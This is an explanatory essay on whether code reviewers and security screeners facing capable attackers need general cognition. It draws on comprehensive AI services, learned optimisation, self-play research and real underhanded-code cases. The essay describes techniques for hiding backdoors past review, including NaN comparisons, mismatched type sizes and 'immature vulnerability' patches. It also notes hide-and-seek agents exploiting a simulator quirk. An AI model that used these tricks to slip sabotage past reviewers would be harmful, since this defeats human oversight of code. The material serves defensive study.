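# Adversarial Inputs and General Cognition in Code Review and Security Screening

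## The question and the argument for general cognition

An adversarial input is one chosen to make the system receiving it err. Spam filters, malware scanners, forum moderators and programmers who check proposed software changes all receive such inputs. In each case, a reviewer (a person, a program or an AI model) decides whether the input is acceptable. Computer security has a long literature on these tasks. AI safety researchers also ask whether a reviewer that must hold out against very capable attackers needs general cognition, meaning reasoning that draws on many domains and models other agents' goals and plans in unfamiliar situations. If it does, it may be impossible to build an excellent reviewer that can only review.

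### One line of code

In February 2014 Apple patched a flaw in the part of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, that verifies a server's identity before opening a secure connection. The code ran a series of checks, each followed by an instruction to jump to the end if the check had failed. In one place the jump, `goto fail;`, appeared twice. The second copy had no condition attached, so the program always jumped there and skipped the remaining checks. Since no check had failed by that point, the code reported success.

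Suppose that extra line arrives in a pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase that someone must review before it is merged. The reviewer would have to judge whether it is a mistake or sabotage. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Was the iOS SSL Flaw Deliberate?* (2014) that he had no idea, but the line fitted three marks of a good backdoor that he had proposed some months earlier: a low chance of discovery, easy deniability and few conspirators. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, whether or not anyone intended it. A backdoor is hidden functionality, placed on purpose, that gives access or privileges to those who know its trigger. The duplicated line is a vulnerability either way, but whether it is also a backdoor depends on facts about its author that are not in the code.

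Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia, tried to infer those facts by thinking about the attacker. In *Speculation About Goto Fail* (2014), he doubted that the flaw was deliberate, and argued that if it was, it could not have been the work of a high-end intelligence agency. The change was too visible and too clumsy, and an agency with covert access to Apple's source code would risk losing that access by using it. This is opponent modelling, which means predicting what an attacker wants, knows or will do next.

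The reviewer doesn't need any of this to decide, because the line should be rejected either way. Commenters under Schneier's post pointed out that a compiler can detect code that can never run, although two common compilers left that check off even in their "all warnings" setting. So a program with no concept of an intelligence agency could have stopped the change. But the same check would have missed a more careful saboteur, who would have left no unreachable code behind.

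### Average case and worst case

How good a reviewer looks depends on who picks the inputs. Let $f$ be the reviewer, $x$ an input, $y$ the correct verdict on it, and $L$ the loss, or cost, of the reviewer's verdict. Average-case performance is the expected loss when inputs come from a fixed distribution $D$:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

Worst-case performance is the largest loss over the set $A$ of everything an attacker can submit:

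$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\max_{(x,y)\in A} L(f(x),y)$$

A reviewer that errs on one change in ten thousand, at a loss of 1 per error, has an average loss of 0.0001. If an attacker can find that one change and submit it, the worst-case loss is 1. This kind of gap occurs in practice, as when Go programs of superhuman strength lose to some weak opponents. A reviewer could close the gap simply by rejecting everything, so any worst-case target has to come with a limit on the false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that the reviewer wrongly flags.

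Much depends on $A$. Research on image classifiers usually keeps it small. In the usual set-up, which *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes, the attacker starts from an ordinary input $x_0$ with correct verdict $y_0$ and may submit only inputs close to it:

$$A=\{(x,y_0):\ \|x-x_0\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the greatest distance the attacker may move from $x_0$, and the attacker picks the input within that distance that maximizes the model's loss. A malicious pull request has no such limit, because it need not resemble any earlier change. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), an adversary is fully specified only when its goal, strategy space and state of knowledge are defined.

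It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observe that any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model defines another distribution of inputs. The defender can collect samples from that distribution and train on them, which makes the problem average-case again. But a defender who has to commit first must withstand every distribution the attacker might produce afterwards.

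### Why comprehensive AI services depend on the answer

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers an alternative to the picture of advanced AI as a single agent pursuing goals across the whole world. In his proposal, called comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform some task, and one of those tasks is developing new services. Together, these systems can do what a general agent could do. Rohin Shah's summary, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources and time. For example, a translation service stops once it has returned the translated text.

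Services in this sense can have broad knowledge. Drexler expects translation to improve with deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, and argues that optimising the system for quality and efficiency would keep its computation on translating. A code reviewer with encyclopaedic knowledge would also fit the proposal, but one that had to form open-ended plans against human opponents would fit badly, because the safety case depends on services keeping to their tasks. Richard Ngo objected in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that services become harder to make individually safe as they become more powerful, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. If adversarial tasks force general cognition into a service, they make it more powerful and, by Ngo's argument, harder to make safe.

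People often act as optimisers, so a system that reasons about people will probably also reason about optimisation, and it could reuse that reasoning to do its own optimising. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) concludes that tasks which benefit from modelling humans seem more likely to produce such learned optimisers. This mechanism is a conjecture about training, and the paper's discussion of it includes no experiment. If it is correct, opponent modelling is the part of the task to worry about.

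Drexler's passages on security mostly concern physical defence against hostile AI agents and don't mention pull requests, but his method also applies to them. Before any real attack, a red team of AI services invents attacks and a blue team designs defences, in simulations that favour the attacker. The deployed system then uses what Drexler calls "risk-averse generalizations of worst-case red-team strategies" to recognise threats. His slides from the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), list red teams and blue teams, and proposers and critics, among the tools for safety.

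The running service therefore gets its knowledge of the attacker from development. Broad thinking is still needed at that stage, because a red team that explores attacks at a superintelligent level is itself a service, and a worryingly broad one. Developers may find it easier to contain the red team in a simulation than in live use, which is an advantage if the simulation is accurate.

Wei Dai, commenting under Shah's summary, doubted that defenders would get a period of "unopposed preparation", because someone could assemble a general agent as soon as the component services existed. He also asked Shah how a service could judge the disruptive effects of new technologies. He argued that a narrow system would easily miss novel consequences, and that a general-purpose reasoner might catch them, but once one existed the world would already have moved past the services model. Shah conceded that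 he could not say how to build such a service, but pointed to the trend of AI systems taking on harder tasks one domain at a time.

Language models have since complicated the question. Drexler's report appeared just before GPT-2, and *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that the core of the model may still hold but needs revising for foundation models, large general systems that developers adapt to particular jobs. Drexler later wrote that general capabilities can support focused roles, while granting that general agents looked easier to achieve than he had thought. A code reviewer built on a language model has knowledge of law and chemistry whether or not the job requires it. It is still unclear how much planning and modelling of people the job requires.

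### The argument in premises

Nobody seems to have published the argument for general cognition in full. Assembled from its parts, it runs:

1. The attacker may draw on any knowledge and any strategy.
2. A reviewer with good worst-case performance must anticipate whatever the attacker might do.
3. Anticipating a strategy takes the same breadth of knowledge and reasoning as devising it.
4. Therefore the reviewer must be at least as broad as the attacker, and against a general attacker it needs general cognition.

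Security practitioners make a claim similar to the first premise. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) describes the probability of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs": an attack path works only if all its steps work, but the attacker needs only one working path. With a hundred independent paths, each having a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The paths may also run through people, such as a tired maintainer who trusts a helpful stranger. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, from a website of explanatory articles on AI alignment, classes human psychology as a "rich" domain. The entry *rich domain* explains that in such a domain the space of strategies is too large and irregular to search, and the known rules give no easy guarantee that some event cannot happen.

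Gilmer and colleagues support the second premise with an existing distinction between reactive defences, which adapt to current attacks, and proactive defences, which must anticipate future ones. A defender who moves first has to be proactive.

Arbital comes closest to the third premise. Its *Cognitive uncontainability* says that anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, also on Arbital, makes the general point that we cannot exactly predict an agent smarter than ourselves, because if we could, we would be that smart.

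An older relative is the law of requisite variety, due to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states it as

$$V(E)\ \ge\ V(D)-V(R)-K$$

where $V(D)$ is the variety of disturbances, $V(R)$ the variety of the regulator's responses, $K$ the variety that passive buffering absorbs, and $V(E)$ the variety left over in whatever the regulator is trying to hold steady. Read quickly, this demands a reviewer as varied as the attacker. But Principia Cybernetica Web rejects that stronger reading because it leaves out $K$, and offers the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment by just two actions, raising or lowering the rate of its random movements.

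Code review departs even further from Ashby's setting. His derivation assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different results. Rejecting a pull request violates this assumption because the codebase stays the same whatever the pull request contained. A reviewer therefore needs only two responses, approve and reject. The hard part is telling harmful pull requests from harmless ones, and the law requires only that the reviewer be able to represent that distinction.

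### Three meanings of breadth

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and that no single scale for it exists because any way of reducing it to one number is arbitrary. "As broad as the attacker" sounds like a comparison on such a scale, but for a reviewer, at least three abilities need to be considered separately.

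A reviewer uses **knowledge of many domains** to see that a change to a compression library affects remote logins. Bellovin **modelled goals** when he asked which agency would use up its access to Apple on such a clumsy line of code. **Open-ended planning** means devising and pursuing long courses of action in unfamiliar situations, as when an attacker spends months winning the trust of a project's maintainers.

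Broad knowledge, goal modelling and open-ended planning are separable abilities. A reviewer may know every programming language but have no model of anyone's motives, or it may guess motives well without planning anything. Comprehensive AI services can easily accommodate broad knowledge. Goal modelling is harder to accommodate, given the conjecture about learned optimisers, and the proposal is meant to keep open-ended planning out of individual services. The argument threatens the proposal only if it establishes a need for more than knowledge, and the third premise does not specify which of these abilities anticipation requires.

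General cognition would not be enough either. Human reviewers have it, but Gilmer and colleagues note that camouflage and disguises deceive people, and that small perturbations can fool people who are short of time.

### Where the argument could fail

Predicting Deep Blue's next move is hard because the move has not happened yet, whereas a reviewer sees the input before deciding. A chess arbiter who plays badly can still check that each of Deep Blue's moves is legal. Reviewers may likewise be able to check effects, such as whether a change lets an unverified server through, instead of predicting people. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes a related point, that confidence that a chess program will eventually win can grow while its next move becomes harder to guess.

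The reply is that seeing an input does not guarantee understanding it. Arbital imagines showing people of the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. They would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they lack the physics. In the example nobody switches the machine on, though, and people standing next to a running air conditioner would notice the cold. Similarly, a reviewer who can run the code can observe what it does, but a backdoor may do nothing until it is triggered, and someone still has to specify which effects count as harm.

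Designers can instead do the thinking in advance, as in Drexler's red-team exercises. Adversarial training automates a small version of this. In the form that *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* describes, each training step finds the inputs within the permitted distance that most harm the current model's performance, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on them. This covers the attacks that the designers' procedure searched for, but an attacker can still study the finished reviewer and respond to it. Gilmer and colleagues report that many published detectors of adversarial examples failed once attackers took the detector into account.

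The first premise may also be too generous, since attackers can rarely change an input however they like. Malware must still function. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone illegally streaming a boxing match past an automated copyright filter, who can crop or re-film the picture as crudely as they like, provided viewers will still want to watch the fight. In a small enough domain, the attacker's skill stops mattering. For example, a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Arbital cautions, however, that every game and every computer is part of the real world, where an opponent may have moves that the game's rules don't cover.

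Finally, the second premise sets a higher standard than many defenders need. Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that protecting against every possible attack is appropriate in high-assurance settings but wrong for financially motivated crime against two billion internet users, where attackers have costs and must expect a profit. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that finding the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than they are worth. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted that mass attackers would prefer to exploit one vulnerability per software version, choose mostly easy ones and be slow to adopt new ones. Their data on two million attack signatures supported these predictions.

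These results depend on attacks being expensive to develop, so they weaken as AI makes that work cheaper. They also describe attackers who need many successful attacks. Someone who plants a backdoor in a library that millions of machines install needs to succeed only once and can spend years trying.

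## Whether competing against opponents makes learners more general

The argument for general cognition concerns what a reviewer needs to do its job, which is separate from how it learned the job. Training against opponents might produce broad abilities even where a much narrower method would have been enough. That would be awkward for comprehensive AI services, since developers would end up with a component more general than its task requires.

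### How opponents set each other's lessons

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a solitaire version of Go. One player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the game into Go, which people have studied for millennia.

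In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a researcher arranges to make learning easier. In an autocurriculum, the learners generate the sequence themselves. Suppose player A settles on a strategy. Player B has to learn both what the best response is and how to carry it out. B's new behaviour makes A's strategy less effective, so A has to learn something new, which changes B's problem again. Each player is only trying to win, but it reaches situations it would never have sought out.

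Competition doesn't guarantee progress. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, players can cycle through the same few strategies forever. Learners also forget, so a new generation may lose to an old one, and designers usually train against a varied collection of past versions to prevent this. Where there are few strategies to find, the process should settle and stop. Leibo and colleagues think self-play can keep producing novelty in very large games such as Go and chess, but they answer "Perhaps not" when they ask whether autocurricula will supply enough diversity.

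### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which one to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. At each moment, the hiders scored 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but earned no points for doing so.

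At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and within another 10 million the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers expected no further strategies. But by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the fort, because the simulator let an agent push itself along while holding the box under its feet. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their fort.

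The agents' results on tests of transfer were much less impressive than their play, which looked increasingly clever. Baker and colleagues fine-tuned them on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions, and compared them with agents that started from scratch or had trained by seeking out unfamiliar states. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at counting hidden objects. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder a little more slowly than agents starting from scratch, despite having built shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were entangled and hard to reuse, and thought the game as it stood would probably not produce a seventh stage.

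### Self-play with language models

Later work examines the same question in language models, which already have broad knowledge before they play anything. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained them on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a miniature form of poker), and a negotiation over resources. One model plays both sides. At the end of each game, the game software gives each player a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw, and training makes the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely.

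Some seats are better than others, as with moving first in tic-tac-toe. For each game $G$ and seat $p$, Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average $b_{G,p}$ of past rewards and train on the difference:

$$A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p},\qquad b_{G,p}\leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p}+(1-\alpha)R_p$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. A win from the favoured seat counts for less than a win from the other seat. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning and their scores on general reasoning fell.

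The table gives average scores, in per cent, on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The middle column gives scores for models that copied 25,000 games played by a stronger model instead of playing for themselves.

| Model | Before training | After copying games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
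| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The last two models had already been trained further to follow instructions or to reason, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may partly be teaching the models without that training to use abilities they already have.

Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games. Kuhn Poker has a three-card deck and at most one bet per hand, and a player needs only a handful of probabilities to play it perfectly. So a language model can get better at mathematics by competing at a task with a very narrow solution. This is the strongest evidence for treating what a model learns from a task separately from what the task requires.

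Liu and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains from self-play to an opponent that keeps improving. When they trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5% but its reasoning gains levelled off. Under self-play, the win rate stayed near 50% because the opponent improved along with the model. The training also transferred somewhat to reasoning about opponents. In an unfamiliar game called Truth and Deception, the smallest model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%, though an ordinary instruction-tuned version of that model, with no training on these games, reached 75.5%.

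### What the follow-ups found

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, reran the official SPIRAL code on the smallest model. Their figures show an average gain of about 4.4 points over the same eight benchmarks, compared with 10.5 in the original. Half of that gain comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math. On two sets of competition problems, the AIME24 score did not change and the AMC-23 score fell from 50% to 45%, a difference of only two problems out of forty. They used less hardware than Liu and colleagues, so the rerun may have been too short.

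Their explanation is that rewarding wins reinforces whatever reasoning produced them. "King beats Queen" and "enumerate the cases and compute the expected value" can both win a hand of poker, but only the second is useful in mathematics. They had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in a sample of the games for how abstract it was and how well it developed, gave the other games the average grade, and adjusted the training signal to favour better reasoning. This raised the score of their SPIRAL rerun by nearly six points. The gain is hard to attribute to competition, because it came from adding GPT-4's grades to the training signal.

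In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models in two stages, so the effect of competing can be measured separately from that of imitation. They had a language model write 26 new games and added three from SPIRAL, for a total of 29 game families. A large model played these games against itself. Smaller models first learned to imitate its transcripts, then played against themselves. On 13 benchmarks, imitation raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play raised it to 64.9. Across four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

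Transcripts of ordinary reasoning problems also worked. The same amount of them, produced by the same large model, brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 60.8. For Mistral-Nemo, ordinary problems worked much better than games (53.7 against 47.9), and SPIRAL's three games left it slightly below its starting score. More variety in the games did help. With the number of transcripts fixed, going from 4 families of games to 23 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5.

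Competition may not be what makes these learners more general. *MARSHAL* (2025) used cooperative as well as competitive games, and reports that the skills carried over to systems in which several models work together. The results may also depend on model size, since every model trained in SPIRAL, *Stratagem* and *GameSmith* is small by current standards, and a frontier model may have little left to gain from playing tic-tac-toe.

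### The evolutionary parallel

Biologists have a similar idea about where human intelligence came from. In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) contrasted apes' ability to solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory with their lives in the wild. The gorillas Humphrey watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little but eat, sleep and play. Wild chimpanzees fish for termites with some skill, but they learn this by imitation and trial and error. Humphrey proposed that the hard problems were other members of the group. As in chess, a social animal has to think ahead through a branching tree of replies, using evidence that is ambiguous and changes with its own actions.

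If outwitting others leads to more offspring, each generation faces cleverer rivals and needs more intelligence to outwit them. Humphrey called this a "ratchet" and expected it to continue until social arguments took up more time than the animals could spare. Later writers called the idea the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, and Leibo and colleagues include it among their examples of autocurricula. The word "Machiavellian" makes the idea sound more adversarial than Humphrey's version, in which the chief role of creative intellect is to hold society together.

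Humphrey thought that this social intelligence eventually produced science and philosophy, but also that people misapply it. A gambler who keeps betting on red after a run of losses is treating the roulette wheel as if it were a person who will eventually give in. A reviewer with the same habit would see schemes behind honest mistakes and raise more false alarms.

The hypothesis predicts that species with more complex societies should be more intelligent. Researchers have mostly tested this with brain size as a stand-in for intelligence. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, found that, after they had controlled for body size and ancestry, diet predicted brain size and several measures of sociality did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters. The sample covered more than 140 species, over three times as many as in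 earlier studies, according to Lab Manager's *Why Are Primates Big-Brained?*

In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien offers two reasons why fruit might matter. Fruit is concentrated in particular places and times and often has to be extracted from a skin, so finding and eating it may take more flexible thinking. It is also rich in energy, which would help an animal to fuel a large brain. The first reason puts foraging in place of opponents as the mental challenge. The second is compatible with Humphrey's account, because it leaves open what the animal used its brain for.

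The replies mostly find a role for sociality as well as diet. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) reach the conclusion in their title, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 published analyses and found that sociality correlates with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet correlates with brain size relative to the body, so part of the dispute is about which measure of brain size to use. *Whatever you want*, whose full title calls inconsistent results in this field "the rule, not the exception", seems about right. Even a firm link between brain size and group size would not show that competition was responsible, since members of larger groups also have more partners to cooperate with.

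### A player with two moves

In hide-and-seek and poker, both sides act, see what happens and act again. In the simplest case, a code reviewer only approves or rejects a change, so in Leibo and colleagues' terms it has almost nothing to learn about how to carry out a decision. An attacker that learns can keep making harmful changes harder to recognise, which should push the reviewer to learn more about software and perhaps to model the attacker's goals. But this gives the reviewer little reason to learn open-ended planning, because it would have nowhere to use it.

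The attacker can use what it learns. If one model is trained in both roles, as in SPIRAL, the reviewer also has whatever abilities the attacker has learned. Developers may be able to avoid this by training separate models, since Baker and colleagues found that hide-and-seek agents with separate parameters still reached all six stages of strategy, although they needed more experience.

The reward also differs, because software can determine who won at tic-tac-toe, but nobody may know whether an odd change to a real codebase was sabotage. Developers can avoid this problem in training by planting the backdoors themselves. But training then rewards any correct verdict, whatever the reason for it, so Feng and colleagues' complaint applies, and the reviewer may learn the training attacker's habits and little about backdoors. An attacker that adapts will drop habits that get it caught, but it may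 also return to an old trick once the reviewer has forgotten it. Storing a list of past attacks is an easy but narrow remedy for this forgetting.

Learners that become strong by competing can also still perform badly in the worst case, as the defeats of superhuman Go programs show. Imitation supplied most of the gain in Li and colleagues' experiments, which may be the most useful result for developers who want a reviewer and not a strategist. If that holds for code review, attacker and defender could compete only in simulation, as Drexler proposed, and the reviewer could learn from the transcripts without competing.

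## Reading code for deliberate deception

Someone who proposes a change to a codebase normally says what it is for. The reviewer works out from the code what the change would do and compares that with the description. If they don't match, the author has either made a mistake or is hiding something, and the reviewer may need to decide which.

A single character can make code do something other than what it appears to do. In 2003, an attacker tried to insert a change into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with `=` where a reader would expect `==`. In the programming language C, `a == b` tests whether two values are equal, whereas `a = b` replaces the first with the second, so a line that looks like a check can change the value it seems to be checking. Honest programmers make the same mistake, so a reviewer can't tell from the missing character whether it was deliberate.

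David Wheeler, a software security specialist, described underhanded code on a mailing list as code that looks innocent and is easy to misunderstand, but does something malevolent (Wheeler, 2021). Its readers believe they have understood it, whereas obfuscated code is obviously hard to read, and a reviewer can reject it for that reason alone.

### The Underhanded C Contest

The best-known competition for writing underhanded code is the Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University started in 2005 and which had run eight times by 2015. Entrants solve a simple data-processing problem in C code that looks clear and trustworthy but secretly misbehaves. Earlier challenges included miscounting votes and shaving money off financial transactions.

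The rules of the Underhanded C Contest (2015) give more points to short, readable programs, to bugs that still look innocent under syntax highlighting, and to bugs that the author could plausibly pass off as honest mistakes if someone found them. Tricking the eye, for instance with a letter l that looks like a digit 1, counts for as much as exploiting an obscure feature of the language. The scoring rewards two of Schneier's marks of a good backdoor, a low chance of discovery and easy deniability. If an entry were perfect, a reviewer who found the bug could not tell whether the author meant it.

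The 2015 task came from nuclear arms control. Two countries have agreed to destroy warheads, and inspectors must confirm that each warhead contains fissile material such as plutonium. A scan of its gamma rays would confirm this but also reveal secrets about its design. The countries therefore agree on a program that compares the scan with a reference pattern and outputs only "yes" or "no". Entrants had to write the comparison so that the country being inspected could get a "yes" for a fake warhead. Unless someone had arranged special conditions, the comparison had to work properly and reject any scan that didn't match.

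*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports that more than 40 people entered and about a third of them used "not a number", a special value the computer stores when a calculation such as zero divided by zero has no defined result. Any test of whether this value is smaller than something comes out false, so a program that rejects a warhead only when its score is below a threshold will pass one with an undefined score. The judges kept most of these entries off their shortlist, partly because C programmers are wary of any division that lacks a check for zero.

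Linus Åkesson's winning entry had no such warning sign. In *Faking Fissile Material*, Åkesson (2016) published the 66-line program and invited readers to find the flaw. The program smooths the two scans and measures how well their peaks line up, which is a standard method. Craver explains that the trick relies on two of the program's files using the same name for different number types, one stored in eight bytes and the other in four. When the first file passes the scans to the second, the second misreads them. As a result, the comparison ignores half of the spectrum and barely distinguishes strong signals from weak ones in the other half. A country could remove most of the fissile material, add something that gave a signal in the ignored half, and still get a "yes".

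Åkesson needed to know how computers store fractions and what gamma-ray data look like to devise this trick, which works only because the scans consist of whole-number counts. To spot it, a reviewer only needs to notice that two files define a number as different sizes. A program could do that by comparing the definitions, with no information about plutonium. Åkesson thought readers were more likely to spot the flaw than to work out how to exploit it. This is a counterexample to the third premise of the argument for general cognition, that anticipating a strategy takes the same breadth as devising it. It isn't decisive, because a reviewer who notices the mismatch but can't see what anyone would gain from it may decide that it is harmless.

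### What ordinary tools would have caught

If a third of the entrants in a contest for originality use the same trick, defenders may be able to catch much deceptive code by checking for a list of known tricks. In *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, Wheeler (2020) tested this idea on the earliest public collection of underhanded code that he had found, from Daniel Horn's 2004 Obfuscated V Contest. The contest asked for programs that seemed to count votes correctly but didn't. Some entries miscounted only on election day.

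Wheeler had 40 working samples, and 25 of them relied on one of five tricks:

| Trick | Samples |
|---|---|
| Misusing macros, which replace one piece of text with another before the program is compiled | 9 |
| Confusing l with 1, or O with 0 | 7 |
| Reading or writing outside the memory set aside for a variable | 5 |
| Hiding working code in what looks like a comment | 2 |
| Writing `=` for `==` | 2 |

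He then chose five countermeasures. Two were style rules, one restricting macros and the other banning names that contain the confusable letters. The third combined coloured text with automatic reformatting to reveal code hidden among comments. The fourth was a tool that watches for memory errors while a program runs, and the fifth was a common compiler with many warnings turned on. At least one of the five caught 30 of the 40 samples. The compiler should have caught another, which had misleading indentation, but its check for that had a bug. Wheeler thought that six of the remaining nine would look suspicious to a human reader, for example because of strange formatting. One of the last three tested whether a vote was "n" or "n", where the second letter should have been a capital.

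All five countermeasures work without a model of the attacker. Someone hiding malice in a program has to make it do a specific wrong thing while appearing to do the right thing, and the easiest way to do both is to imitate a mistake that programmers already make. Tools for catching honest mistakes therefore catch many deliberate flaws too.

But the 75% figure is probably too favourable. Wheeler acknowledges that he picked the countermeasures after studying the samples, and he judged what the memory tool would find without running it on every program. The contestants were trying to fool human readers and had little reason to avoid these tools, whereas a real attacker could check their code with the same compiler before submitting it. Wheeler suggests keeping some countermeasures secret for this reason. He also didn't measure false alarms, which are a familiar problem with strict style rules.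 He cites Les Hatton, who applied a well-known set of C rules to real code and found that far too few of the violations were real problems.

Even with the organisers' explanations of how each program cheated, Wheeler found some of the attacks hard to locate. In four cases the explanation was wrong, misleading or described an attack missing from the published code. He got better with practice, although the samples were also ordered from hardest to easiest.

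The list of tricks was least useful for cryptography. Many winners of a separate Underhanded Crypto Contest exploited technical weaknesses in the cryptography itself, which can exist even when the C code is tidy. Wheeler concluded that specialists have to review such code in depth. That requires deep knowledge of one subject, which a narrow reviewer could have.

### The hypocrite commits affair

Unlike contest judges, who know that every entry is malicious, the maintainers of a real project see mostly honest work. One of the few attempts to test maintainers on deliberate flaws ended in a scandal.

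Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, of the University of Minnesota, studied whether someone could get vulnerabilities into open-source software by hiding them in apparent improvements. Their paper *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* calls these changes "hypocrite commits", a commit being a recorded change to a codebase. *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* describes the idea behind them, an "immature vulnerability", in which the code has all but one of the conditions for a vulnerability. A patch that fixes some other bug then supplies the missing condition. The patch can be a real fix, so its stated purpose is true but incomplete.

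In 2020 they tried this on the Linux kernel without telling its maintainers. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes a later article by Jonathan Corbet, an editor of the Linux news site LWN, who counted five patches from two false accounts. Three contained real bugs. The maintainers accepted none of those three, though the bug was not always the reason.

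Three patches are far too few to estimate how often such an attack would work. The reasons for rejection also matter more than the outcome, because a kernel maintainer who turns down a harmful patch for an unrelated fault might accept the same bug in a tidier patch.

The affair became public in April 2021, when more poor patches arrived from the university. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the kernel, took them for another experiment and banned the whole university from contributing. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board soon said that the new patches appeared to be in good faith. Kroah-Hartman was an experienced reviewer who considered the author's intentions and had recent evidence of deceit from the same institution, but he still seems to have misjudged those intentions. An LWN reader remarked that the patches were so bad that nobody could have told them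 apart from sabotage.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the board then reviewed 435 earlier commits from the university. It found 349 to be correct and 39 in need of fixing. Later commits had already repaired another 25, and the rest no longer mattered or fell outside the inquiry. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported that none of the deliberately buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel. The larger problem for kernel users was the 64 faulty commits, about 15% of the total, that had passed review with no sign of intent to deceive.

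The audit also shows where intent matters. Maintainers can reject a bad patch without knowing why its author wrote it, but suspicion about the author justified more effort in checking everything else from the same source. In this case, 85 developers re-examined 435 old commits, which nobody does over an honest mistake.

Sarah Jamie Lewis and other researchers had objected to the study months before, in a December 2020 letter to the chairs of the security conference that had accepted the paper. In the letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they complained that the study had experimented on human subjects, namely the developers. Consent became the main issue. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), Wheeler cited the Belmont Report, the basis of US rules on research with human subjects, which requires informed consent for behavioural as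 well as medical studies. Another commenter thought this overblown, arguing that real saboteurs don't ask permission and that comparing a bad patch with medical experiments trivialises those experiments.

In an open letter quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, Wu and Lu's group apologised for wasting the maintainers' effort without their knowledge or permission. The group had not asked permission because maintainers who knew about the experiment would have been on the lookout. Human review is hard to measure for this reason, since people read differently when they expect a trap. Companies that send their staff fake phishing emails have the same problem, and as a commenter on LWN noted, they solve it by having someone senior approve the test. The university called the project "inappropriately designed", and the group withdrew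 the paper.

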